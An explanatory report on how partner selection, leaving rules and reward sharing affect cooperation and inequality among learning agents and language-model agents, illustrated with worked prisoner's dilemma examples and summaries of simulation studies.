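# How AI agents' partner selection and reward sharing affect cooperation and inequality in multi-agent systems

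## What partner selection, reward sharing and bargaining power mean

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, usually computer programs, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. In many such systems, the agents have to settle whom to work with and how to divide the rewards. Partner selection is any rule or decision by which an agent chooses, keeps, refuses or leaves those it interacts with. Reward sharing is any way of dividing a jointly earned reward. The agents may negotiate the division, a rule may fix it, or later payments may change it. Partner selection and reward sharing affect each other.

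### Three agents and one job

Suppose agents A, B and C can take one paid job per round, and the job needs exactly two of them. A is the most productive, so a pair that includes A earns a fee of 12, while B and C together earn 6. The agent left out earns nothing that round.

If A and B could work only with each other, and neither was in a greater hurry, they would probably split the fee 6 and 6. But A can also work with C. C's best alternative is half of the 6 that B and C would earn together, so C would join A for anything above 3, leaving A with almost 9. A therefore has no reason to accept less than 9 when working with B, and B has no reason to accept less than the 3 it could get with C, so the split is about 9 to 3. This split isn't perfectly stable, because C might offer to work for less than 3 rather than sit idle. Theories of team formation, of which the Shapley value is the best known,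 also differ on where the shares should settle.

The split affects who stays. If A offered B only 2, B would do better with C, and A would earn nothing. Earnings in turn affect the alternatives agents have in the next round. If A spends part of its 9 on better tools and its jobs then pay 14, the same reasoning gives A 11 and its partner still 3. An agent that has gone several rounds without pay may be unable to wait for a better offer.

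Over many rounds, A always works, while B and C take turns. A averages 9 per round and the others 1.5 each. This gap of 7.5 comes partly from inclusion, which is how often an agent is part of a deal, and partly from terms, which are what it receives when it is. If B worked every round at its usual 3, the gap would still be 6, so 6 comes from terms and the other 1.5 from the rounds B sits out. A remedy such as a minimum share would change B's terms but would not get B hired more often.

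### The social dilemma inside a pair

So far both partners do their work, but in practice each may be able to slack and still collect. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The standard two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026). Each entry is the agent's own payoff, and b > c > 0.

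| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | b | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | b + c | c |

With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator it exploits gets 0.

An agent that cooperates gives up c = 1 whatever its partner does, getting 3 instead of 4 if the partner cooperates and 0 instead of 1 if the partner defects. The partner gains b = 3 in either case, going from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4. Each act of cooperation adds b − c = 2 to the pair's total, but an agent that considers only its own payoff in this round will defect. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone.

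Even with partner selection, cooperating lowers an agent's expected reward in the current round by exactly c, as Russell and colleagues show for every stay-or-leave rule they study. The agent can recover this loss only later, through better partners. A cooperative partner gives an agent b more than a defecting one, so over two rounds, cooperating increases the agent's total expected reward only if it raises the chance of meeting a cooperator in the next round by more than c/b, which is one third with these numbers. Under random matching, the comparison condition, agents cannot choose their partners, so cooperating does not raise that chance.

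### Surplus, alternatives and bargaining power

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains the vocabulary of bargaining with a house sale. The seller will take no less than £50,000 and the buyer will pay up to £70,000. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, the total the two sides gain by reaching an agreement. Both want the sale, but they disagree about the price.

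The disagreement point is what each side gets if the current negotiation fails. For A and B it is zero each if the job lapses before either can look elsewhere. An outside option is what an agent can get by leaving the negotiation for another partner or for solo work. People often assume that any outside option helps, and Muthoo's example shows why that is wrong. If two equally patient parties would settle at £60,000, a rival bid of £59,000 does nothing for the seller, because the buyer knows she would not take it. A rival bid of £65,000 pushes the price up to £65,000. In the same way, A's option of working with C is worth 9, more than the 6 it would get from an even split, and so it changes the deal. B's option is worth 3 and merely sets a floor. (The Nash bargaining solution, the most familiar formula for such splits, starts from the disagreement point.)

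Bargaining power is anything that helps an agent get a larger share. Its sources include better alternatives, patience, skill, scarcity and the ability to harm the other side. Skill and scarcity are easy to confuse. A earns its 9 partly because it is productive and partly because no other agent is as productive. If there were a second agent as good as A, B could partner with that agent instead.

Muthoo argues that poor parties are usually more eager to settle quickly and that richer ones can exploit this, so an agreement that benefits both can widen the gap between them. This completes the three-agent cycle by linking earnings back to alternatives. But the argument is about people and countries, and does not automatically apply to software. The designer of a learning program sets how heavily it discounts future reward, and having little money does not make the program more impatient. For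 such agents, earnings affect later alternatives only if they carry over in some other way, for instance by paying for tools, computing time or the right to enter the next job.

### Why total reward and its distribution belong together

Total reward is a reasonable score for a single agent, but it can hide a lot about a group, such as how unequally its members share the reward. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) made this point for learning agents that harvest a shared resource, and paired total reward with a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient.

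The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents have the same payoff and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. It is the sum of the payoff differences between every pair of agents, divided by the number of agents times their total payoff. For four agents with payoffs 1, 1, 3 and 5, the six pairs differ by 0, 2, 4, 2, 4 and 2, which add up to 14. The total payoff is 10, so the coefficient is 14 / (4 × 10) = 0.35.

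If all four agents defect on one another and earn 1 each, the Gini coefficient is zero because their rewards are equal. It is also zero if all four cooperate and earn 3 each, although everyone is three times as well off. If all four earn nothing, the formula divides zero by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small number to the denominator, so the coefficient in this case is also zero, indicating perfect equality.

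The three-agent case shows the opposite danger, that of looking only at the total. The table compares average earnings per round under random matching and under two versions of free choice. Under random matching, A cannot threaten to leave, and each pair splits its fee evenly.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching, even split | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0.07 |
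| Free choice, a rule fixes an even split | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.17 |
| Free choice, negotiated split | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 0.42 |

Free choice of partners raises the total from 10 to 12 because the most productive agent now works every round. The sharing rule determines whether B and C lose from this change. They earn as much as before with a fixed even split, but half as much with negotiation.

An experiment with people produced the same kind of conflict between measures, with a lower Gini coefficient under the sharing rule that left players with less money. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), groups of four received money from a common pool and decided how much to return, and the money they returned grew. When every player received an equal share regardless of past returns, the pool usually collapsed and players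 kept little in total, but the Gini coefficient was only about 0.1. When shares were proportional to what each player had returned, players kept more, but the coefficient was just under 0.4. Players who received little had little to return, and so received even less the next time. Of the proportional games, 60% reached the last round with at least one active player, but none reached it with all four active.

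The two goals need not conflict. Koster and colleagues also trained an AI system to allocate the pool, with the sole objective of maximizing total earnings. Under this system, players kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and the coefficient was just over 0.2.

Comparing coefficients between studies requires care. The maximum for n agents is 1 − 1/n, so 0.5 is total inequality in a pair but only moderate inequality in a large population. The coefficient also depends on the time window. In any single round of the three-agent case, one agent earns nothing, so the coefficient is higher than it is over the long run. It also depends on where the payoff scale places zero. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the dilemma doesn't change the incentives, but it raises the coefficient for a lone defector and its victim from 0.5 to 1. Finally, agents may receive equal rewards for unequal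 work, so *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds a measure of how evenly agents share the labour that benefits everyone.

### Kinds of agent, and why people are the comparison

The simplest agents follow a fixed rule written by a programmer. A famous example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) explains that evolutionary models put many such rules in one population and let those with higher payoffs spread. No individual has to reason or learn. In a common version, agents copy neighbours who have received higher payoffs.

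A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, note that such an agent uses only its own reward, whereas an agent that copies others needs to know what they earn. A result about one kind of agent may therefore not hold for the other.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave purely selfish reinforcement learners the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 from the table above. Under random matching, the agents learned to defect. When they could choose partners based on each candidate's last action, about 15,000 rounds of training led to mutual cooperation in most encounters. Inequality was greatest before that point, when agents that always cooperated earned far more than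 agents that always defected. So a rise in inequality does not by itself mean that anyone is exploiting the cooperators.

Language-model agents are large language models that act repeatedly in an environment, usually by reading and writing text. Their behavior depends on their training and the wording of a task as well as on its rewards. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard theory, this only changes the units. Yet across 10,000 pairs of agents, all five models changed how often they cooperated. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%. Three of the five were their makers' small, cheap models, so the size of the effect in the strongest systems is an open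 question. But a cooperation rate measured with b = 3 and c = 1 may not hold with b = 300 and c = 100.

Experiments with people provide a check on these models. O'Connor argues that an evolutionary model can show which behaviour selection would favour, but that only data can show whether real agents behave that way. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people regularly reject low ones. An agent in B's position that behaved like a person might turn down 3 out of 12 even if that left it worse off, and the 9-to-3 split would then not last.

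It is unclear how closely language-model agents, which are trained largely on human writing, resemble people. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, on the same task, done alone and in pairs. Pairing raised rewards by 1.44 points per trial for people and by 2.44 for the agents. In this task, the human result matched the direction of the effect on agents but understated its size.

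## How the freedom to leave a partner makes cooperation pay

An agent gains from cooperating only if having better partners later makes up for the payoff c it gives up now. The freedom to leave can make this happen. If cooperators stay with each other and leave defectors, an agent that cooperates tends to keep its cooperative partners, while one that defects loses them.

Leaving can also help a defector escape retaliation by moving on to a partner it has not yet cheated. The simulations of evolving strategies in *repeated games with partner choice* included both effects, and substantially more cooperation evolved when agents could leave than when they could not. One reason was assortment, meaning that cooperators tended to end up with other cooperators.

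### Four rules for staying or leaving

Russell and colleagues analysed four rules that decide, after each round, whether a pair stays together.

| Rule | The pair stays together | What cooperating does to an agent's next partner |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | only if both cooperated | makes a better-than-average partner likelier |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | only if both defected | avoids a worse-than-average partner |
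| Always stay | always | nothing |
| Always switch | never | nothing |

An agent using Out-for-Tat responds to defection by leaving its partner, whereas one using tit-for-tat would defect in return. Either partner can end the relationship, so a defector cannot force its partner to stay.

In the model, each agent has a single probability of cooperating, regardless of what its partner has done. When a pair splits, each agent's next partner is drawn at random from the whole population. The agents learn by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely when it has brought more reward. They update their behaviour after each episode, which lasts a fixed number of rounds, so cooperation spreads if it raises an agent's total reward over an episode.

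### The two-round case, step by step

Suppose b = 10, c = 0.5 and each episode lasts two rounds. Half the agents cooperate with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9, so a random partner cooperates with probability 0.5.

Under Out-for-Tat, an agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 0.5. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, which happens half the time. Nine in ten kept partners cooperate with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, so a kept partner cooperates again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The other half of the time, the agent gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 0.5. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the chance that the agent's second-round partner cooperates from 0.5 to 0.66, the average of 0.82 and 0.5. With b = 10, this increases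 the agent's expected benefit in the second round by 1.6.

The variance of the cooperation rates, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is also 0.16, because every agent's rate is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5 and 0.4² = 0.16. To see why the two figures match, let Y be a random partner's cooperation rate and μ the population mean. After cooperating, an agent can expect its next partner to cooperate at the rate E[Y × Y + (1 − Y) × μ], which equals E[Y²] + μ − μ². After defecting, it can expect μ. The difference, E[Y²] − μ², is the variance.

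Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, and in the second round no future partner can repay it. The learning signal for cooperation, added up over the episode, is therefore

b × variance − 2c.

In the example, the signal is 1.6 − 1 = +0.6, and the agents learn to cooperate more. Suppose instead that half the agents cooperate with probability 0.4 and half with probability 0.6. The mean is still 0.5, but the variance is only 0.01 and the signal is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so cooperation declines. A partner's cooperation is now only weak evidence of what it will do next. A kept partner cooperates again with probability 0.52, compared with 0.5 for a stranger. If all agents had the same rate, keeping a partner would be no different from drawing a new one. The mechanism therefore works only if agents differ enough in how often they cooperate.

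The reverse rule gives the same two-round signal. An agent that cooperates always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 0.5 on average. An agent that defects keeps its partner half the time, usually one that cooperates with probability 0.1, so its next partner cooperates with probability 0.34 on average. The gap is again 0.16, but here it comes from keeping defectors together. In longer episodes, the later benefits are greatest for agents that already cooperate often under Out-for-Tat, and for agents that rarely cooperate under the reverse rule.

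Always staying fails because these agents do not respond to what a partner has done. If A cooperates with B today, A loses c and B is no more likely to cooperate tomorrow. (Threats of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a lasting pair, but only if the agents react to each other's past actions.) Always switching fails because A's next partner is drawn at random whether or not A cooperates. Under both rules, the signal is −c for every round, and Russell and colleagues prove that the average learning process ends in universal defection.

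### How much variety, and how long an episode

The variance in cooperation rates, which lie between 0 and 1, cannot exceed 1/4, the value it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. The two-round signal can therefore be positive only if b/4 > 2c, or b > 8c. Russell and colleagues give b > 4c as the necessary condition, which is true but too weak. With b = 6 and c = 1, for example, their condition holds, but the highest possible signal is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Even b > 8c is a bare minimum, because the maximum variance requires agents that always or never cooperate, and such agents do not learn in this model. An agent's cooperation rate x changes at a speed proportional to x²(1 − x)², which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1.

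Longer episodes relax the requirement, since only the last act of cooperation has no future to repay it. For H rounds, Russell and colleagues show that the signal is at least

(H − 1)(b × variance − c) − c

whenever the two-round signal is positive. With a variance of 0.16, the earlier example gives at least +9.4 over ten rounds, against +0.6 over two. The variance that suffices falls from 2c/b, which is 0.10 in the example, towards c/b, which is 0.05. The true signal can be higher still, because the bound counts only the partner an agent has immediately after each act of cooperation, and a good partner may stay much longer.

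Cooperation that spreads this way also tends to limit itself. As agents become more cooperative, they become more alike, so the variance falls and the signal shrinks. In the two-round example, average learning stops when the variance falls to 0.10, before the agents reach full cooperation.

Actual learning is noisier than the average. Russell and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 1,000 agents each, over five million episodes, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. Under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into a cooperating cluster and a defecting one, while defection took over under the other two rules. In one set of runs, the distribution of cooperation rates started with a single peak around 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. The formula gives a slightly negative signal for this distribution, 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, but a cooperative cluster formed anyway. This is probably because agents with similar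 starting rates have different luck with their partners and learn different lessons, so their cooperation rates diverge. A higher learning rate strengthens this effect, and it created enough variety to support a cooperative cluster even when every agent started at exactly 0.5.

Evidence from human players provides some support for the prediction of a mixed population. In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) combined a prisoner's dilemma experiment with a theoretical model and concluded that leaving defectors produces a stable mix of cooperation and defection rather than full cooperation.

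### Learners that pick their partners

The best-known learning experiment on partner selection, by Anastassacos and colleagues, is older than this theory, and its agents had more freedom. In each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game and chose any one of them as a partner. The pair then played the prisoner's dilemma once. The agents learned through Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing.

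Cooperation would be impossible in the two-round model with b = 3 and c = 1, because b is far below 8c. These agents had two advantages over the ones in that model: they could look for cooperators instead of drawing a partner at random, and they could respond to a partner's last action. They could therefore always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or play the opposite of tit-for-tat.

Training went through four phases. At first, nearly all agents learned to defect, because they did not yet know how to choose partners and cooperating did not bring them better ones. From about episode 2,500, they became good at finding cooperators, but mostly to exploit them. From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell as more agents learned tit-for-tat and began to defect against partners that had just defected. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their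 previous game, and mutual cooperation had overtaken exploitation as the most common outcome. Cooperation became stable after about 15,000 episodes, which never happened under random matching.

At first, partner selection made things worse for cooperators. Around episode 2,500, the agents that always cooperated received the great majority of selections but earned about as much as everyone else. They were included far more often, but on poor terms, because many agents chose them in order to exploit them. Being chosen became valuable only once enough other agents retaliated against defectors.

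When a tit-for-tat agent punishes a defector by defecting, other agents become less likely to choose it as a partner because its last visible action was a defection. Agents that always cooperate avoid this penalty and still benefit from the punishment of defectors. They therefore earned the most in the third phase, even though cooperation depended on the tit-for-tat agents.

### Agents that learn when to leave

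Earlier work on Out-for-Tat had imposed the rule on the agents. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested whether selfish learners would discover it themselves. They also removed the agents' ability to choose a particular partner. Twenty Q-learners started in random pairs, and before each of the 20 rounds in an episode, either member of a pair could leave. The program then randomly re-paired all agents from broken pairs. Each agent saw only its current partner's last action. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner.

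Cooperation still came to dominate, and populations of 40 and 60 agents gave practically the same results. The agents learned to play tit-for-tat and to use Out-for-Tat when deciding whether to leave. Some also learned to stay after a partner had defected, even when staying reduced their own rewards. When partners changed at random, regardless of what the agents had learned, defection took over as usual. The ability to leave a partner can therefore be enough to sustain cooperation, without a free choice among candidates or a rule written by the designer.

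The limited choice of new partners in Leung and Turrini's simulations probably helps cooperation. An agent that leaves draws its next partner only from those currently available, not from the whole population as in the policy-gradient model. Pairs of contented cooperators are not available, so the pool tends to fill up with defectors and the partners who have just left them. An agent therefore loses more when a good partner leaves.

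### Adding punishment and reputation

If agents lose reward by retaliating, one remedy is to reward them for it. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested this in groups of five Q-learning agents. Each agent had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. At the start of an episode, agents either chose partners by these scores or got partners at random, and each pair then played ten rounds. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment) or an agent they weren't playing with (third-party punishment), and some groups could use both.

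An agent that punished another lost 10 units, and its target lost 3. Punishing a defector also earned the punisher a bonus and raised its reputation by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered the punisher's reputation by 3. With a bonus of 7, punishing a defector still left the punisher 3 units worse off, and agents did not learn to punish or cooperate, even in the groups with partner selection. With a bonus of 12, the punisher gained 2 units, and groups in all six conditions learned to cooperate. A better reputation and the partners it might attract did not make up for a loss of 3 units, so cooperation depended on the outside bonus.

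Partner selection made a smaller difference. It raised cooperation somewhat in groups with direct punishment and smoothed out recurring waves of defection, but it slightly delayed cooperation in groups with third-party punishment. All six conditions included some form of punishment, so the comparison measures what selection adds to punishment and can't show how well selection and reputation would have worked if no agent could punish.

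Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, but direct punishment with partner selection produced the highest total reward. In the third-party groups, some agents kept punishing cooperators, which reduced the group's total reward by 13 units each time. Punishing a defector reduced it by only 1 unit after the bonus.

### Defectors who move on

This assumes that a defector loses something by changing partners. If it can find a new cooperator at once, it can cheat, leave and cheat again. Giving agents more information about candidates may not solve this, because defectors can use that information too.

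Son and colleagues repeated the design of Anastassacos and colleagues with 32 agents and varied how many of a candidate's past actions the others could see. With one action visible, a defector cannot tell an agent that always cooperates from a retaliator whose last partner cooperated. When five or ten were visible, defectors could pick out the unconditional cooperators as partners, because retaliators had some defections on their record. They moved to another cooperator when a victim began to retaliate. Mutual cooperation eventually reached similar levels, but it peaked after about 100,000 rounds, whereas with one visible action it had spread within the first 50,000.

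Revealing each agent's identity reduced cooperation more. When agents could see identities and one past action, mutual cooperation ended below 30% of encounters. This is because a defector only has to learn to exploit the one agent it picks, while a popular cooperator may face several defectors in the same round and has to learn to retaliate against each of them by identity. Selections also became more unequal, as measured by their Gini coefficient. When agents could see identities and five or ten past actions, they relied more on those actions and less on identity, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

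Having more possible partners can also reduce cooperation when agents cannot choose among them. In another set of simulations by Son and colleagues, agents met random neighbours in a network, and defection was more common in densely connected networks. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same one twice in a row, so a neighbour's retaliation affects it less.

One way to deter defectors that no one recognises is a hazing period, in which new partners always defect on each other before they start to cooperate. Suppose this period lasts one round. Agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. An agent that cheats an established partner gains 1, because it gets 4 instead of 3. It then has to start again with someone else and gets 1 instead of 3 in the first round, a loss of 2 that leaves it worse off overall.

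Selfish agents can learn to cooperate even when they know nothing about new partners. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), 20 Q-learners had no information about new partners but could behave differently in the first round of a relationship than in later ones. They learned to defect in the first round and mostly to stay whatever their partner did. From the second round on, they mostly used tit-for-tat or always cooperated, and they left partners that defected. Cooperation stabilised only after about a million episodes, far longer than when agents could see a new partner's record.

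How long the hazing period must be depends on the payoffs. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies an evolutionary model in which a pair returns to the start of its planned sequence of actions whenever the two partners' actions differ. For very patient agents, a cooperative sequence is stable only if the number of opening defections exceeds the one-time gain from cheating divided by the loss in each opening round. If a lone defector's payoff is 4, that ratio is 1/2, so one round is enough. If the payoff is 5, the ratio is 1, so a second round is needed because cheating would break even with only one.

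The Q-learners in *Defection at First Sight* had the payoff of 5 but sustained cooperation with one special opening round. Their wait for a new cooperative partner was probably longer than that one round, because two tit-for-tat agents that open by defecting keep defecting until one leaves or happens to try cooperating.

Hazing is a wasteful form of protection because two honest agents also have to go through it. The evolutionary model tends to produce more hazing than necessary, since a wider range of starting populations evolves towards sequences with unnecessary opening defections than towards the most efficient sequence.

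### Mistakes and the cost of searching

Under Out-for-Tat, a single accidental defection ends a good partnership, and learning agents defect by accident because they continually try random actions. The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues acted at random in 5% of their games, so a committed cooperator would defect by accident in about 2.5% of them. If two such cooperators followed Out-for-Tat, their partnership would last about 20 rounds on average. The agents in Leung and Turrini's simulations that stayed after a defection may have been useful because they kept such partnerships going, although the same tolerance would help a deliberate defector.

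Some randomness is still necessary. When Anastassacos and colleagues lowered the rate of random actions too far, their agents had not reached the cooperative phase even after twice as many episodes. Raising the rate moved the agents through the phases of learning faster, but they ended up cooperating less.

In most of these models, searching doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, because an agent that leaves has a new partner by the next round. Adding a penalty k for each change of partner to the two-round model strengthens the signal for cooperation under Out-for-Tat. An agent that defects always incurs the penalty, while one that cooperates avoids it whenever its partner also cooperates, so the signal rises by k × μ. With half of all actions cooperative (μ = 0.5) and k = 1, the signal in the first example rises from +0.6 to +1.1. Under the reverse rule, cooperators always have to move and the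 signal falls to +0.1, so the two rules support cooperation equally well only when there is no penalty for moving.

This calculation assumes that agents follow the rule, but agents that decide for themselves will stay with a defector if the fee for leaving is too high. In the same example, an agent paired with a partner of the 0.1 type gains (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4 in the next round by switching to a random partner. If the fee is above 4 and only one round remains, the agent does better to stay and be exploited. A fee can therefore discipline defectors when it is moderate but protects them when it is high. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar result in earlier research, where either cooperators or defectors could benefit from partner selection, depending partly on the penalties for rejected offers and for sitting out.

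An agent may also leave a partner to work alone. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022), an agent that opts out receives a safe income. Agents that always opt out cannot keep cooperation stable, because other strategies easily displace them. Opting out in response to a partner's past behaviour works much better, and a small payoff for opting out was enough to produce almost full cooperation.

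### Partners who cannot refuse

In the simulations by Anastassacos, Son, Dasgupta and their colleagues, an agent could choose its partner but could not refuse an agent that chose it. This one-sided choice lets cooperators seek each other out but not avoid defectors, and Out-for-Tat works partly because agents can avoid defectors. Popular agents also play more games than others, which can make them richer or poorer depending on the payoffs.

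With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0, so the game doesn't reduce what it has earned elsewhere. On the scale Son and colleagues used, that agent loses 0.3, while mutual cooperation earns each agent 0.2. An agent that cooperates with three partners, one of whom defects, therefore makes only 0.1 in total. Refusing the game with the defector would save it 0.3, more than it earns from either of the other two games.

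Leung and Turrini's design is fairer in that either partner can leave, but an agent still has to play at least one round with whomever it meets. Priklopil, Chatterjee and Nowak (2017) modelled full mutual consent. When two agents meet, each recognises the other as a cooperator or defector with some probability, and they play only if both accept. If the other's type is unknown, a trustful agent accepts and a suspicious one declines. They found that suspicion can help cooperation, because it stops unrecognised defectors from exploiting others. However, it can also leave two cooperators who fail to recognise each other without partners, so they miss a game that would have benefited both.

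## How language-model agents behave when they can choose and remember partners

The learning agents in the last section needed thousands of rounds to discover that they lose good partners by defecting. A language-model agent can work this out from a description of the rules before it plays. But it also brings habits from its training text, which may determine how it acts regardless of its partner. Most language-model agents do not learn from reward during a game, so partner selection promotes cooperation among them only if they recognize that cooperating helps them keep good partners, and act on it.

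### Habits that ignore the partner

People cooperate more with someone they will meet again. In an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept one partner for 100 rounds, but only 28.5% when partners changed. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) used this experiment as a benchmark for five small open models playing the same game, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. Falcon and Gemma stayed above 87% in both. Gemma's rate fell from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners, the largest drop of any model. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

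The two changing-partner conditions did not match closely. The models' opponents had no memory, and the models saw no record of a particular opponent's past behavior. The prompt also instructed the models to act as human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy. Still, it specified whether the opponent would change, and none of the five models responded as people do.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested the same kind of rigidity in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The models played with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a waste. The best response was to contribute nothing, but every model contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was already settled.

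Language models can also tend to defect. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models (counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two) to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, each played once. The newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Defection is the best choice for a selfish agent in a game played once, so this is not a failure to adapt. But it means the finding that language models cooperate by default holds only for particular models and prompts.

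### Keeping and cutting links

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system in which agents choose whom to stay linked to. Twenty agents start without links. After an encounter, each agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation, adds a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep that partner for later rounds. It can also gossip to a third agent, which may then revise its view and cut a link.

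Ren and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini five times in each of three settings: the prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one side can break its promise about sharing the returns. The table gives the cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
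| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The prompts described half of the agents as altruistic and half as self-interested. If both halves played equally often, the altruists could account for at most 50 percentage points of the 93% cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. Under the same assumption, the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time when there was neither reputation nor gossip, despite their descriptions. In the same game, RepuNet also raised cooperation with models other than GPT-4o mini, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

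It is harder to tell how much of this came from partner selection. An agent can use its record of partners to decide whom to keep, but also how to treat those it meets. The agents also assessed their own reputations in writing, which Ren and colleagues hoped would encourage good behaviour. Removing the reputation module removed all of these influences at once. Snapshots of single runs do show cooperators forming dense clusters and defectors ending up isolated, as the theory of partner selection predicts.

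Agents that can cut links do not always do so to exclude defectors. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) put eight agents in a network for 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. Between rounds, the program offered agents the chance to drop a neighbour or add a new one, and told them what the other agent had just done. In one type of network, with four small models mixed together, the Phi3 agents cooperated only 28% of the time and the Gemma3 agents 44%. Yet the average agent ended up with 6.5 of the seven possible neighbours. Only about two of the 28 possible links were missing, so the defectors kept nearly all their partners.

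The wording of the prompt strongly affected cooperation in this experiment. The cooperation rate was 65% with neutral instructions, 93% when agents were told to maximise the whole society's wealth, and 89% when they were told to maximise their own. The 89% rate is hard to explain if the prompts simply made agents more or less selfish. Small models may handle a task differently when it has a clear goal.

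Agents may also have preferences about partners that they did not learn from rewards. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents chose among candidates with equal capabilities but different personality descriptions. Agents given no personality mostly picked conscientious partners, while agents described as conscientious mostly picked vigilant or open ones. The type of task also strongly affected their choices. If such preferences are common, some agents will get more work than others for reasons unrelated to how well they cooperate.

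### Leaving a match

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, let agents leave a repeated prisoner's dilemma after any round and move on to their next opponent. Each tournament had six agents running on the same small open model. In one version, every agent played all the others for its own score. In another, the agents formed two teams of three and played only the rival team. In the third, they also played their teammates. The prompts called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the models.

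| Cooperation rate | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The freedom to leave a partner did not produce much cooperation by itself. Without teams, Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated only about a fifth of the time. One likely reason is that a defector lost little when its partner left, since its next opponent had never seen it play. In the learning experiments where leaving did promote cooperation, by contrast, defectors risked ending up in a pool of other defectors. Agents could leave in all three versions, so the experiment does not show whether they would have cooperated even less without that option.

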